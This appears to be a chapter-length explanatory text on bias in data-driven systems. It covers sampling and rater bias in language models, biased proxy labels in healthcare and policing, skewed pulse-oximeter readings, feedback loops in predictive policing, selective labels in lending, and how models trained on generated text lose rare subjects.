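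*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares models with the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. Although a Chinese company developed the model, it scored only 0.817 for China with questions in English and 0.850 with questions in Chinese. Where a model was developed therefore seems to matter less than the text it was trained on and the language of the question.

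Researchers can rarely examine that text, but a few developers publish theirs. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training sets of three open models. The large collections used early in training had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In two smaller sets, used later to adjust one of the models, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data and in the models correlated at 0.88, and most models already showed the pattern before any adjustment.

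The correlation covers only eight issues and does not prove that the text caused the stances, though it is hard to see where else an unadjusted model could have got them. The ratios are also based on numbers of documents, not people. A small number of prolific writers could produce most of the political text on the web, so the ratios may not match public opinion.

The effect of raters is harder to establish. The early evidence came from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put 1,498 questions from American opinion polls to nine models. Models trained only on web text came closest to the views of moderates and people with low incomes, while OpenAI's adjusted models came closer to those of liberals, graduates and people with high incomes. OpenAI had described a similar group of raters in a paper. Many were young and had degrees, and almost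 none were over 65. All nine models reflected the views of over-65s poorly. But an adjusted model from AI21 Labs did not shift in the same way as OpenAI's, so human feedback does not always move a model towards the views of educated liberals.

Later work supports this. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, which learn from raters' choices and then score a language model's answers during training. The models favoured much the same groups, and most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Differences between the raters might explain why this differs from the OpenAI result, but *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that little is known about who rates the answers in most datasets used to train reward models.

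Some projects now recruit raters more widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked answers by their own values. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), whether raters should mirror the public depends on their job. Their proportions matter if they speak for the public, but a wide range of people matters more if they supply evidence, such as which answers are harmful. A minority that makes up 1% of the public may need to be far more than 1% of the raters if a company wants to learn what its members find insulting.

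Matching public opinion is not always the right aim either, because a perfect match would also reproduce people's prejudices, as Santurkar and colleagues note. But a government that uses a model in place of an opinion poll does need a match, and groups whose opinions the model predicts badly lose some of their influence.

### Reweighting, and when it works

The usual repair for population bias is to give each record a weight equal to its group's share of the target population divided by the group's share of the data. On the platform, each young user gets a weight of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and each old user 0.6/0.3 = 2. Out of 1,000 users, the 700 young ones count as 400 people, 320 of them supporters, and the 300 old ones count as 600, with 180 supporters. The total is 500 supporters in 1,000, or the correct 50%. After weighting, the 1,000 answers are only about as informative as 700 equally weighted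 ones.

Reweighting works only if the ministry knows both each group's share of the public and which users belong to it. Suppose it has to guess users' ages and gets 20% of each group wrong. The users it labels old will include 140 young people, and their apparent support for the policy will be 48% instead of 30%. Reweighting then gives 59%, so more than half of the original error remains.

The analyst also has to choose the right groups to weight by. The Facebook survey weighted its answers by age and gender but not by education or race. People with no education beyond high school, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults. Political party probably mattered too, but neither big survey included a question about it, and the law prevents the Census Bureau from asking. The problem is worse for web text, since most pages don't record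 the author's age, income or politics.

Even with the right groups, reweighting is reliable only if the people in the data resemble the absent members of their group. Old people who use a social platform may think more like the young than other old people do. If 45% of them support the policy, against 30% of all old people, reweighting lowers the estimate from 69.5% to 59%, which is still 9 points too high. Reweighting can even make the estimate worse. If only 10% of the old users support the policy, the raw figure is 59%, because their unusually low support partly offsets the excess of young people in the data. Reweighting corrects the age mix but doubles the effect of the old users' low support, giving 38%, which is 12 points too low. Reweighting also can't correct for a group that is missing altogether, because the data includes nobody from that group to weight.

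Household Pulse probably had this problem. It weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May 2021. Unless many respondents misreported their vaccinations, they must have differed from people of the same education and race who didn't answer. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos poll using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The poll's estimate was then 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the difference therefore came from how the two surveys found people, not from the weights.

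Simulated respondents can fail in the same way. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had language models answer survey questions as hundreds of invented people. Reweighting GPT-6-sol's invented people to match a real survey's mix of sex, age, education and region barely changed the results. On three of five questions in an American version, 97% to 100% of the invented people gave the same answer, and reweighting cannot restore disagreement that the model has left out. Asking a model directly what percentage of a group would choose each answer may work better. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) found this more accurate than impersonation in 77% of cases, but tested only GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

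For surveys of real people, it is better to reach those who are usually absent. In one Axios-Ipsos round, 21 of the 995 respondents had no internet access of their own. When Bradley and colleagues left those 21 out, the estimated vaccination rate rose by half a percentage point, moving further from the true rate.

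## Measurement bias: recorded values that stand in for the real thing

Researchers caught the error in the big vaccine surveys because health authorities had counted the vaccinations. No such count exists for most of what AI systems are built to predict, such as who is really ill, who has committed a crime, who would do a job well or who most needs help. Organisations instead train their models on proxies such as diagnoses, arrests, managers' ratings and bills, and the models pick up any measurement bias in them.

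### How a proxy goes wrong

A proxy can leave out part of what it is meant to measure. A university that wants students who will succeed might train a model to predict their grade average. Suresh and Guttag point out that this ignores other kinds of success, which some groups of students may achieve more often than others.

A proxy can also be less accurate for some people than for others. Doctors are more likely to miss or misdiagnose a condition in women when self-reported pain is one of its symptoms, so diagnoses show less accurately which women have the condition than which men do. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how the British benefits system Universal Credit measured monthly income by adding up the wages paid within a one-month window. This misstated the income of many people with irregular paydays. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000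 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

Or people may apply the same measure differently to different groups, like the factory supervisors who watched one site more closely than another.

Random errors that affect everyone usually do less harm. Suresh and Guttag say that, given enough data, a model trained on randomly noisy records will learn the same parameters as one trained on correct records. This holds for random error in a numerical label, but not for error in a feature. Suppose an exam mark equals ability plus luck, and luck varies as much as ability does. A student who scores 10 points above average is typically only 5 points above average in ability, so a model learns to count only half of the extra points, however many students it trains on. If one group's marks contain more luck, a model that can tell the groups apart will discount that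 group's marks further, and the group's most able members will get less credit than equally able people in other groups.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach use their methods. They call each of these things a construct, and say a measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is named for. They ask seven questions to judge whether it does.

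| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | A chief executive should come out with a different social status from a barista |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole idea and nothing else? | Income understates the status of a rich artist who earns little |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures? | A teacher with excellent reviews from colleagues and parents got a low effectiveness score |
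| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that went into no part of it? | Height should roughly predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers have good reason to believe? | People of lower status tend to have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A worktop set for standing height shuts out a wheelchair user |

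They also ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Many American school districts score teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for teaching quality. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the score must also have reflected something else.

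One widely used model of this kind consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more poor, non-white or disabled pupils. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that better teachers might be avoiding those schools, but think it far more likely that the scores reflect the pupils' disadvantages. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to observe lessons or check whether teachers' scores change when they move to another school.

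Including consequences in the list is debatable. A ruler measures height correctly however a kitchen fitter uses the result, so one could blame the fitter for the faulty kitchen. But the fitter's mistake was to measure standing height when the customer needed a worktop she could reach from a chair, and nobody can spot that mistake without asking what the measurement is for.

Machine learning teams usually test a model by checking its predictions against records they kept out of training. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this test can miss the harms caused by a bad measure, because those records use the same measure.

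### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Suppose a city has two districts of 10,000 people each, and 10% of the people in each district commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol the first district more heavily and detect 60% of its offenders, compared with 30% in the second.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Offenders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
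| Offenders police detect | 600 | 300 |
| Offending rate in the records | 6% | 3% |

A model trained on these records predicts that people in the first district are twice as likely to offend as people in the second. Its builders test it on the records of 2,000 people from each district that they held back from training. These records show 120 offenders in the first district and 60 in the second, as the model predicted. The test confirms that the model predicts detection, but it cannot show that the model is wrong about offending. A fairness measure that treats the same records as the truth cannot show this either.

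If a court uses the model to decide whom to release before trial, the 9,000 people in the first district who did nothing wrong carry twice the risk score of the 9,000 in the second. (If the city also sends its patrols where the model finds most risk, it will shape the next set of records too.)

Comparing the model with a rival product wouldn't expose the error if the rival also learned from arrests. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other arrest-based tools, but the agreement would be falsely reassuring because all of them would miss the same undetected crimes and count the same false arrests.

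Collecting more arrest records would not help either. Leaving false arrests aside, the relationship is

recorded rate = true rate × detection rate

A recorded rate of 6% could come from a true rate of 10% and a detection rate of 60%. It could also come from a true rate of 6% and a detection rate of 100%, or from 20% and 30%. More records would make the estimate of 6% more precise, but choosing between these explanations requires information about detection from another source, because the records contain only the product of the two rates.

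### Medical bills as a measure of need

The most thorough study of a biased label concerns American health care. Hospitals and insurers run "care management" programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses data that outsiders rarely get, including one such product's inputs, its scores, the label it learned from and the patients' later health.

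The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The product used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

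At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and other measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

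The cause was the label the product was trained to predict, which was each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. They do, but the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to get transport, time off work or child care. Some Black patients distrust the health system because of its past treatment of Black people, and doctors may treat them differently. In one trial that assigned Black patients to doctors at random, those with a Black doctor accepted more preventive care.

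The score predicted cost well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared predictions with bills would have found no bias against Black patients. The bills were also correct, so they carried historical bias as a record of spending and measurement bias only when used as a measure of need.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three models that were identical except for what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

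| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. The model became better at finding ill patients, though somewhat worse at finding expensive ones.

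The study's best-known figures are larger. According to its summary, fixing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase came from a simulation rather than a new label. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used people's actual illnesses, which a working model would have to predict, so the table better indicates what changing the label can achieve.

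Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among people with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The maker had some reason to choose this label, since reducing costs was one aim of the programmes and most of the industry used the same one. But the evidence suggests that care management does not lower costs overall. It mostly prevents sudden crises, so avoidable cost is a better label even for a buyer who cares mainly about money.

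Counting chronic conditions is also an imperfect way to measure health, because it misses undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients had more of these, the true gap in health was wider than the study found.

### What has happened since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues told the manufacturer about their findings, and it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients, 75 times as many as in the original study. The bias remained: at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing the label with one that combined health and cost, while keeping the rest of the model the same, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The 2019 paper describes adding improvements like this to the product as a goal and does not report that this had been done.

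According to press coverage in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the product was Optum's. New York's health and financial regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, that autumn.

The case has since become a standard test for researchers. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* reports a method that identified the distorted cost label from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* advises developers to check whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. It also describes the same problem in features, where a model of stroke risk used colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries as predictors of higher risk. None of these causes strokes,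 but all are common in the records of people who use a lot of health care.

According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), payments to the private insurers in Medicare Advantage, part of the American public programme for older people, are still based on past spending, which is lower for some groups because of poor access to doctors and missed diagnoses. Researchers have used claims from 4.3 million people to test corrected formulas. Cost is a more natural thing to predict here, since the payments have to cover insurers' bills. But payments based on low past spending leave less money to treat the people who went without care.

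### Instruments that err by skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light. Analysing blood taken from an artery is more reliable, but it is slower and hurts.

Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring oxygen level of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a dangerously low level, under 88%, in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The study relied on patients' recorded race, which is itself only a rough proxy for skin colour.

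In 2022 an expert panel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, concluded that prescription oximeters performed differently in patients with dark skin and that this put them at greater risk. The panel added that other factors, such as poor circulation, explain some of the difference. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which recounts the panel's findings, says that laboratory studies suggest the accuracy of some oximeters differs by skin tone, especially when oxygen is low, which is when an accurate reading matters most.

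These errors pass into any model that uses the readings. Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will deteriorate, and a dark-skinned patient with a true level of 88% gets a reading of 92%. The model treats her like a light-skinned patient whose level really is 92%. It could learn to correct for this if it had accurate outcomes and each patient's skin tone, but hospital records usually list race at best. If the hospital also uses oximeter readings as the label, by defining "low oxygen" as a reading under 90%, the labels contain the same error and the model can't learn to correct it.

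The FDA has moved slowly. The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to a critique by Lipnick and colleagues summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA's 2013 guidance asked makers to include only two dark-skinned people in a test, or 15% of the participants, whichever was more. The FDA warned the public in 2021, and in January 2025 it published a draft to replace the 2013 guidance. According to the FDA's announcement, makers would test more people, measure their skin tone both by eye and with an instrument, and label devices that perform comparably across skin tones. MedTech Dive reported that the draft also recommends that makers re-examine oximeters already on the market.

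The draft is not final, and even final guidance would not bind manufacturers. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the oximeter document as "under construction" and left it off both priority lists. In October 2026 it moved up to the second-tier list for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The FDA publishes documents on that list if it has the resources. The draft also excludes oximeters sold as general wellness products, which the agency does not review and many people buy for home use.

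Manufacturers have meanwhile acted. Medtronic, which dominates the market, agreed to warn its hospital customers in California about possible errors on darker skin, as Healthcare IT News reported. The company has since won clearance for a system designed to work more consistently across skin tones. Philips won clearance for a new sensor in July 2026. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, gives its accuracy across diverse skin tones as 1.6%.

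That figure is a root mean square error, the industry's usual measure of accuracy, which combines bias and scatter. Like other overall figures, it can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a device's readings scatter by 1.5 points for everyone but also run 2 points high on dark skin. Its error is 1.5 for light-skinned people and √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 for dark-skinned people. If 15% of the test readings come from dark-skinned people, the overall error is 1.7, only slightly above the figure for light skin. Buyers therefore need the error for each skin tone.

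### Human ratings and model ratings

Many labels come from people's judgements. To train a filter for abusive posts, a company pays people to mark thousands of examples as toxic or harmless, and their reading of a post depends on whether they know its author's dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that filters trained on widely used sets of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In an experiment, raters who were told a tweet's probable dialect were significantly less likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive.

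The experiment shows that the raters' labels partly measured unfamiliarity with a dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) later found that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic. A filter trained on such labels would remove some Black users' ordinary posts and leave up some of the abuse aimed at them.

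Developers now often use one language model to rate another's answers, because this is much cheaper than paying people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's questions to these model judges. The judges do well on at least one of the questions, since Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the same study found that model judges tended to prefer longer answers and could change their verdict when the answers swapped places. A score that rises with length partly measures length, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Newer judges may show these biases less.

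Model judges can also inherit a prejudice against dialects. *Rejected Dialects* tested reward models on matching texts in African American and mainstream white English. The models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for the texts in African American English, and often gave them lower scores. Agreement with human raters cannot rule out this prejudice, because the raters may share it. A model that has learned the prejudice can rate millions of answers, compared with the few thousand posts a prejudiced rater might label, and another model can learn from all of those ratings.

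### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to choose a label closer to the goal. This worked for the care-management software, where the maker changed only what the model predicted and kept the same patients, features and training method. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that such biases are fixable, but that creating good new labels requires a deep understanding of the subject. Sometimes the organisation already has the better label, as the hospital did with its patients' diagnoses, but police can't switch labels in the same way because they have no record of undetected crimes.

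Where no better label exists for everyone, a team can get an independent measure for some of them. A hospital can take blood samples from some patients and compare them with the oximeter readings. A city can ask 1,000 people in each district, anonymously, whether they have committed an offence. If everyone answered honestly, the survey would put the rate at about 10% in both districts, give or take 2 points. That would show that the recorded 3% is wrong, which even a million arrest records could not do. People do lie about crime, so the survey has errors too. But they are unlikely to match those in the arrest records, so a disagreement between the two would give the city a reason to investigate.

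A team that knows how the errors arise can account for them in the calculation. Dividing each district's recorded rate by its detection rate gives 6%/0.6 = 10% and 3%/0.3 = 10%. This correction requires accurate detection rates. If the city wrongly believed that police detect 45% of offenders in the second district, it would calculate a rate of 6.7% there, and the first district would still look worse. The correction also works only for groups. No formula can identify the 700 offenders among the 9,700 people with clean records in the second district.

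Removing a feature can help too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common belief that more information always improves a prediction. When the label is a proxy, a feature may mainly help the model predict the proxy's errors. In the example, the district is unrelated to who offends but strongly related to who gets caught. A model without it predicts 4.5% for everyone, which makes it worse at predicting arrests but better at comparing people's risk of offending. Removing a feature failed in the lending example because savings affected repayment. A team therefore has to know whether a feature is related to the real outcome or only to the proxy, which it can't learn from the proxy's records.

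The last resort is to abandon the prediction. Jacobs and Wallach say that people should not use a measure whose consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. Their claim that a tool which uses arrests as a proxy for crime can only make racist policing worse seems too sweeping, because the distortion depends on the offence. Police learn of most murders but few cases of drug possession. A judge without a risk score may also draw the same wrong conclusion from the same arrest record. The case for abandoning a prediction is strongest when nobody can check the proxy, the error probably falls on one group, and the decision can take away people's freedom or jobs. The value-added scores came close to meeting these conditions. Some districts dismissed teachers over low scores, often without giving them any way to contest the result.

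Imperfect measures are not all equally bad. This answers developers who might object that complaints about proxies would rule out all prediction. Jacobs and Wallach accept that no measure is perfect, and treat validity as a matter of degree, which a team has to argue for. How much an error matters depends on how large it is for the decision at hand, whether it falls mainly on one group, and whether a better measure is within reach. The cost label put sicker Black patients behind healthier white ones, and the hospital already had the data for a better label.

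An organisation can also adjust how it uses a measure to allow for its faults. A hospital that knows its oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in patients with dark skin can keep using them, provided staff follow up a borderline reading with a blood test instead of discharging the patient.

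## How a system's decisions become its next training data

Many systems keep gathering data after launch, and their own decisions affect what they gather. Police record more offences where a model sends them, and a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. A small error in the first records can therefore persist or grow even if every later record is accurate.

### Patrols that create their own records

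Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police happen to have recorded 55 offences in the first and 45 in the second. Every day they send all their patrols to the district with more records, and the patrols record 5 offences there. After ten days the records are 105 and 45, and the first district's share has risen from 55% to 70%. The records would be the same if the second district had ten times as much crime, because no patrols go there to record it.

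How the error changes depends on how police use the records. If they divided patrols in proportion to the records, they would add about 2.75 offences a day in the first district and 2.25 in the second, and the first district's share would stay near 55%. If they divided patrols equally, the records would reach 305 and 295 after 100 days, and the first district's share would fall to about 51%, almost removing the original error.

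Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this effect in Oakland, California. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen from the type, place and time of past crimes. They also estimated drug use across the city from a national health survey, to compare with the police records. Estimated drug use was fairly even, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

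Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Bias already in the records produced this disparity without any feedback loop. To test for a loop, they increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the new records back in. Predicted crime in the targeted places rose further and further above that in the rest of the city.

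The 20% was an assumption, and customers did not use PredPol to predict drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because a health survey could be compared with the police records. She adds that the loop would arise with any crime if patrols find more of it where they go. That condition may not hold, since patrols may also prevent crime.

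*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that, in a simulation of Baltimore, a feedback loop concentrated patrols in certain areas, but the bias was not specifically against Black neighbourhoods. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate in the simulation than the older method of sending patrols to fixed hotspots, though its bias grew faster in most scenarios.

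### A model of the loop, and a correction

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent recorded crimes in district A, and black balls those in district B. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

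When the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If the urn starts with 55 red and 45 black balls, the share will typically settle within 5 points of 55%, and years of further patrols won't bring it to 50%.

The urn model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, however small the difference. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a patrol that has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, only 52% of them would go to the second district.

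If both districts start with 50 records and police never delete any, the second district would typically need more than a trillion recorded crimes before it held 90% of the total. Deleting old records speeds up this shift, because recent patrols then account for more of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts where each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day. The busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model came to send every patrol there. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

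Ensign and colleagues correct for uneven patrols by discarding discovered crimes more often in places that police visit more often. Suppose officers spend 90 days in district A and 10 in district B and find one crime a day, which gives 90 records from A and 10 from B. The police keep 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, leaving 9 from each. They don't need to change the prediction software, because they only filter its input. When the researchers filtered PredPol's input this way, its predictions fluctuated around the correct split.

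The correction works only if every district gets some patrols. If all of them go to the first district, as in the example with 55 and 45 records, there are no records from the second to keep. An hour of patrol must also reveal the same share of offences in every district. If officers detect a larger share in one district, the filter will leave that measurement bias in place.

### Evidence from police forces

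Simulations have to assume how patrols affect the records, but Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured the effect in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. The PredPol software marked squares 500 feet wide on a map, and officers patrolled them between calls. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol predicted, which changed the squares officers saw. The software kept calculating the squares from the old settings in the background, so Jabri could compare places officers were told to patrol with similar places they would have been told to patrol without the change.

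Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 squares, but they also appear to have increased recorded traffic incidents. Whether a patrol makes later patrols in the same place more likely therefore depends on the type of crime. Deterring burglars reduces recorded burglaries, so the software becomes less likely to send the next patrol there. But when officers stop drivers, they add records, and a system trained on traffic offences would send more patrols to the same streets. Jabri also found wider gaps between Black and white people in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime. The gap for violent crime widened because arrests of white people fell.

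Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Inside the squares marked on the maps, arrests were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower.

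Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, though the random assignment makes the comparison hard to slant. More seriously, the analysts' maps may have had the same bias as the algorithm's. The trial also could not detect a loop that builds up over months, because the algorithm's days and the analysts' days fed the same crime records. And the algorithm used burglaries and car thefts, which are mostly reported by victims. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a system learns from arrests or from offences that police can choose not to pursue.

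The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) examined more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. But Gizmodo, which worked on the investigation, acknowledged that the reporters could not know whether officers had followed the predictions or whether any arrests had resulted. So there is good evidence that real predictions target neighbourhoods unevenly and that patrols change the records, but none of these studies followed one force's data for long enough to observe the bias growing.

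Some cities acted without waiting for that evidence. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz and Oakland banned predictive policing soon afterwards, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

### Refused applicants leave no evidence

A lender that wrongly refuses someone never finds out, because it can't observe whether that person would have repaid the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which cases get a label. Courts have the same problem, since they can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release that defendant.

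Suppose a lender approves groups of applicants whose repayment rate is at least 90%. Freelancers have a true repayment rate of 92%, but only 22 of the first 25 who borrowed repaid. The lender therefore estimates their rate at 88% and stops lending to them, so its estimate stays at 88% permanently. A group with a true rate of 92% will have three or more defaults in its first 25 loans about a third of the time.

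Further lending corrects estimates that are too high. If shop workers really repay 88% of the time but 23 of the first 25 did so, the lender will keep approving them and learn the true rate from a few hundred more loans. Over time, the lender corrects the estimates that were too high but keeps those that were too low. This harms groups with few early records most, so representation bias can prevent the lending that would have corrected it.

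*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls training on approved applicants alone a naive solution. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that such shortcuts do not guarantee fairness. They train a second model to predict the missing labels and estimate how much its errors distort the fairness measure. In partly simulated tests, their method did about as well as a system that knew every true label. A real lender can't check the second model this way because it lacks true labels for the applicants it refused. If the freelancers it refused differ from those it approved in something the files don't record, the predicted labels may be wrong too.

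Approving some rejected applicants at random would provide real labels. Suppose the lender earns £200 on a loan that a customer repays and loses £1,800 on a default, so it needs a 90% repayment rate to break even. It would normally reject 10,000 people a year, but now approves a random 5% of them. If 400 of these 500 people repay, the lender loses £100,000, and 100 people have a default on their credit records. In return, it learns that about 80% of the people it would normally reject would repay, give or take 3.5 percentage points.

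The lender may not be able to judge freelancers from that average. If they make up a tenth of the rejected applicants, only about 50 will get a loan, and the estimate for them will be uncertain by 7 or 8 points either way. The lender could instead approve 500 freelancers, narrowing the uncertainty to about 2.4 points. If their true rate is 88%, the lender loses £20,000, and if it is 92%, the lender earns £20,000 and can keep lending to them. Testing a group close to the cut-off is cheap, but the lender needs a random sample of everyone to find mistakes about groups it hasn't thought to check.

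Random approval also means treating people with identical applications differently. This is easier to defend when the alternative is that nobody like them ever gets a loan, but the lender should limit the size of the loans so that a default does less damage. If a criminal court released defendants at random to learn who reoffends, one of them might harm someone. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) therefore includes the losses from decisions made during learning as part of the problem.

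Hiring is a better place to experiment than lending, because an interview costs an employer much less than a bad loan costs a lender. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a program that screens CVs partly to learn about candidates. Even evaluating such a program on old records is subject to the selective labels problem, because if it picks someone the firm never interviewed, nobody knows how that interview would have gone.

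### Models that learn from generated text

Language models now learn from web text that includes a lot of text written by earlier models. Waters and Honenberger give the example of a model that learns geography partly from older models' answers. It may repeat and amplify their invented facts and their tendency to use English place names instead of local ones.

Rare subjects can disappear from training data even if no model is biased toward common ones. Suppose 1% of a collection of texts describes a small community. A model trained on this collection generates 200 new texts, reproducing that proportion on average, and the next model trains only on those. There is a 13% chance that none of the 200 mentions the community, in which case no later model can learn about it. If every later model is trained the same way, the community eventually disappears from the data 99% of the time. Including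 the original human texts in every round prevents this, because each new model then has texts about the community to learn from.

Stereotypes can grow in the same way if models exaggerate them. Suppose women are 80% of the nurses in human-written stories, which is odds of 4 to 1, and every model doubles the odds in its training data. In the stories written by the first model, which is trained on the human ones, 89% of nurses are women. If each later model is trained only on the previous one's stories, the share passes 98% by the fourth model. If half of each later model's training data is human-written and the rest comes from the previous model, the share levels off at about 93%, which is still higher than the first model's 89%.

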